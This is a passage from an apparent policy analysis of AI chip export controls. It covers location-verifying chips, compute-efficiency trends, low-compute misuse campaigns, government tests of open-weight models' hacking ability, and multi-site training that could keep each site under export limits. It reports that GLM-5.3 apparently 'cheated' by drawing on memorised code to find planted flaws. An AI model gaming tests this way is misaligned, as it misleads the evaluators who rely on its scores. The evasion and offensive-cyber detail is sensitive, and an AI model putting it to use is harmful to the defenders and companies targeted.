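The rule may also change. The government is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had previously asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that request as evidence that the Bureau had exceeded its powers.

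### Tracking chips

Rules on paper do not stop smugglers, who had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. One proposed remedy is a chip that can prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

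distance ≤ 300 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2.

If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a request and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler could keep the chip offline or try to extract its key. But if a chip stopped replying, the manufacturer would have a reason to question the buyer before selling them more chips.

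Barnett and colleagues rated how ready such methods were in 2025:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Watching for new chip factories | High |
| Inspecting chip factories | Medium |
| Location checks built into chips | Low |
| Checking that new chips contain working control mechanisms | Low |

"Low" means that no working prototype existed. Nvidia has since developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays, but software is easier to tamper with than a mechanism built into the chip.

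Location checks would not detect rentals, because a chip in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would correctly report that it was in Malaysia. The government also has to know who the customer is. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

### How long does a lead in chips last?

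Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a task that needs 1,000 chips today will need

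1,000 × (1/2)^(24/8) = 125 chips

in two years. The answer is 36 chips if the halving time is 5 months, and 305 if it is 14.

Running models may be getting cheaper even faster. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a RAND study of test scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models, found that the model size needed to score 35% on a set of six tests fell about tenfold in a year, which means it halved every 3.6 months. The real gain is probably smaller, because some developers tune their models to do well on popular tests. Puri also notes that GPT-4.1 cost about a fifteenth as much to use as GPT-4 had two years earlier, in early 2023. That means the price halved about every six months.

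The leader benefits from the same progress. After two years at Ho and colleagues' rate, an owner of 100,000 chips can do what would once have taken 800,000. A follower with 10,000 chips also becomes eight times as productive, so it can do what the leader did some time ago, but it still has only a tenth of the leader's effective computing power.

A simple model shows how long the follower has to wait. Suppose that both sides use the same methods, that the computation for a given result halves every eight months, and that both sides' stocks of chips grow 2.6-fold a year. What each side can do with its chips then doubles about every 4.2 months. If the leader has R times as many chips, the follower is behind by

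4.2 months × log₂ R.

A tenfold lead in computing power puts a country about 14 months ahead, and a hundredfold lead about 28. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China, which would put China about a year behind. The actual gap between the best closed and open-weight models is closer to half a year, at least in hacking. Chinese developers may be narrowing the gap by devoting more of their chips to a few models, renting chips abroad, or training on the output of American models.

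The formula also suggests that closing even large leaks adds little time. Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Without them, the American lead in computing power would have been 1.5 times as large, which adds only two and a half months.

### Threats that need hardly any chips

Some harmful uses of AI need so little computing power that no export control could stop them. Puri broke real cases of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images into the text, images and audio that an AI system would have to generate. Puri then measured the work on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and repeated the calculation for different model sizes and campaign lengths.

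Nearly all the campaigns could run on a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop computer, neither of which was under export control. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough even by the highest estimates.

Puri measured the computing power but not whether the campaigns would succeed, and concedes that models this small may not be good enough for all of them. Other research suggests they can carry out at least part of a campaign. In one experiment Puri cites, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a group of people.

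Governments could not solve the problem by lowering their limits, because lower limits would often stop ordinary users, such as hospitals and call centres, before they stopped fraudsters. Puri made the same measurements for speech transcription, spam detection, protein research and other common uses, and all of them needed more computing power than the harmful campaigns.

### How close are the open-weight models?

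Breaking into a company's network takes a much stronger model. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which was about to become the strongest open-weight model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far each model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target. The leading closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

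On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The network had no defenders, so the result applies to small and poorly protected companies. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which most customers cannot do.

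Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at hacking. The developer's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains the base model on particular tasks. A developer short of chips can therefore make a model much more dangerous without repeating the initial training.

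How close GLM-5.3 came to the closed models depends on the test:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, code execution (UK AISI and CAISI) | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits (Anthropic) | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Multi-stage attacks (Irregular) | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 and 12 of 12, in separate tests |
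| Two simulated companies (Vals) | DeepSeek: 73% of goals | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: about 81% |

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) and *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* (Qazinform) report Irregular's figures. *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (Mediafax) reports that the testing company Vals compared DeepSeek with an OpenAI model that only approved customers can use. The two ExploitBench rows use different set-ups, so scores can be compared within each row but not between the two.

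Open-weight models seem to come closest to closed models on short, well-defined problems. Four months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at building single exploits, but GLM-5.3 finished few of Irregular's long attacks. In Vals' harder scenario, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, DeepSeek achieved 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's model achieved 27. DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 an attempt, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model.

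AISI found the same difference with GLM-5.2, which was four months behind the closed models on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But it may not be shrinking steadily, since Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 no closer to the closed models than GLM-5.2 was.

Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding software flaws may come from memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, and comparing the programs with that code could reveal what had changed. Remembered code would help less with a company's private software.

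### Training across many sites

A country or group that cannot assemble one large cluster might train a model on many small ones. The difficulty is sending the corrections that the copies of the model exchange after each step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, these take up 200 gigabytes, and a link of 100 gigabits a second needs 16 seconds to send them. If ten sites with 10,000 H100s each process a million tokens per step, the arithmetic for that step takes only

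(6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶) ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 0.15 seconds.

The chips would be idle 99% of the time.

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced the problem in *DiLoCo* (2023) by having each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With eight groups of chips, this worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication. In the example, 500 steps would take 75 seconds, followed by a 16-second exchange that could partly overlap with the next round.

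The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The run used up to 14 groups of chips on three continents, some of which joined or left partway through. By the training formula, it took 6 × 10²² operations, about 1,700 times fewer than a run of 10²⁶. Large companies can train at a much larger scale over fast private links between their own data centres, as Google did when it trained the first Gemini Ultra across several sites.

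When a model is trained across several sites, each site's copy drifts from the others between exchanges, so adding sites or waiting longer between exchanges can produce a worse model. Each site also has to hold the whole model and its training records, unless engineers split the model between sites, which requires much more frequent communication. Holding all of this for a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 560 H100s per site. Volunteers with gaming computers could not take part, but a company that rented that many chips in each of many countries could.

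Each of those sites would be below the American limit of 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together to prevent this, but enforcing it depends on somebody noticing that the sites exchange hundreds of gigabytes or more at regular intervals. Small batches of smuggled chips would also become more useful for training.

### What spreads and what stays scarce

If an attacker needs only one copy of a model, a new ability spreads in about half a year. Thirty-two H100s can run Kimi K3, and no export control can keep 32 chips out of a large country. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind the leading models, then by about the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download one that can break into a hardened network like AISI's Zero Energy.

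Until then, the newest models give their owners abilities that others lack. Help Net Security reports that on the Zero Energy range, OpenAI's two newest models devised techniques and built tools for the problems they met, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A rival can copy these abilities later, but it will have missed the months when defenders had nothing similar.

The ability to run very large numbers of agents stays scarce for longer. If one country has ten times as many chips as another and both run the same open-weight model, the first can run about ten times as many copies. Better methods let both run more copies but don't change the ratio. Export controls therefore have a more lasting effect on how many networks a rival can attack or defend at once than on whether it can attack one at all.

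### Do controls speed up China's own chip industry?

The main argument against export controls is that they create customers for Huawei. A Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's and write software for them, and its purchases help fund their improvement. China's lukewarm response to the H200 offer fits this argument, since a government that expected to rely on American chips for years would have less reason to hesitate.

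China was already trying to make its own chips before export controls. In 2015 it set a 2025 target of producing 70% of the chips it used. Its manufacturers had money and customers, but they still lack the best lithography machines and enough high-bandwidth memory. More orders from Chinese developers cannot quickly fix either shortage.

Suppose that the controls leave China with a tenth of its rival's computing power but also make its stock grow fourfold a year instead of 2.6-fold. China would still need more than five years to catch up:

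ln 10 ÷ ln(4 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 5.3 years.

The controls would gain the United States time in the first few years even if the critics are right about Huawei. They would put it at some disadvantage later, when Huawei could also sell chips to other countries.

Controls on equipment and memory seem easier to justify than controls on finished chips. Both reduce China's computing power, but withholding Nvidia's chips also sends customers to Huawei. Withholding lithography machines limits what Huawei can make for them. Selling H200s while withholding the machines would keep some Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, but it would also strengthen China immediately, since every 100,000 H200s would add about 5% to the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

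Licences, location checks and limits on rented computing power work only while rivals want chips that depend on American technology. If China can one day make enough good chips without that technology, the United States will no longer be able to restrict China's supply and will know much less about how many chips China has.
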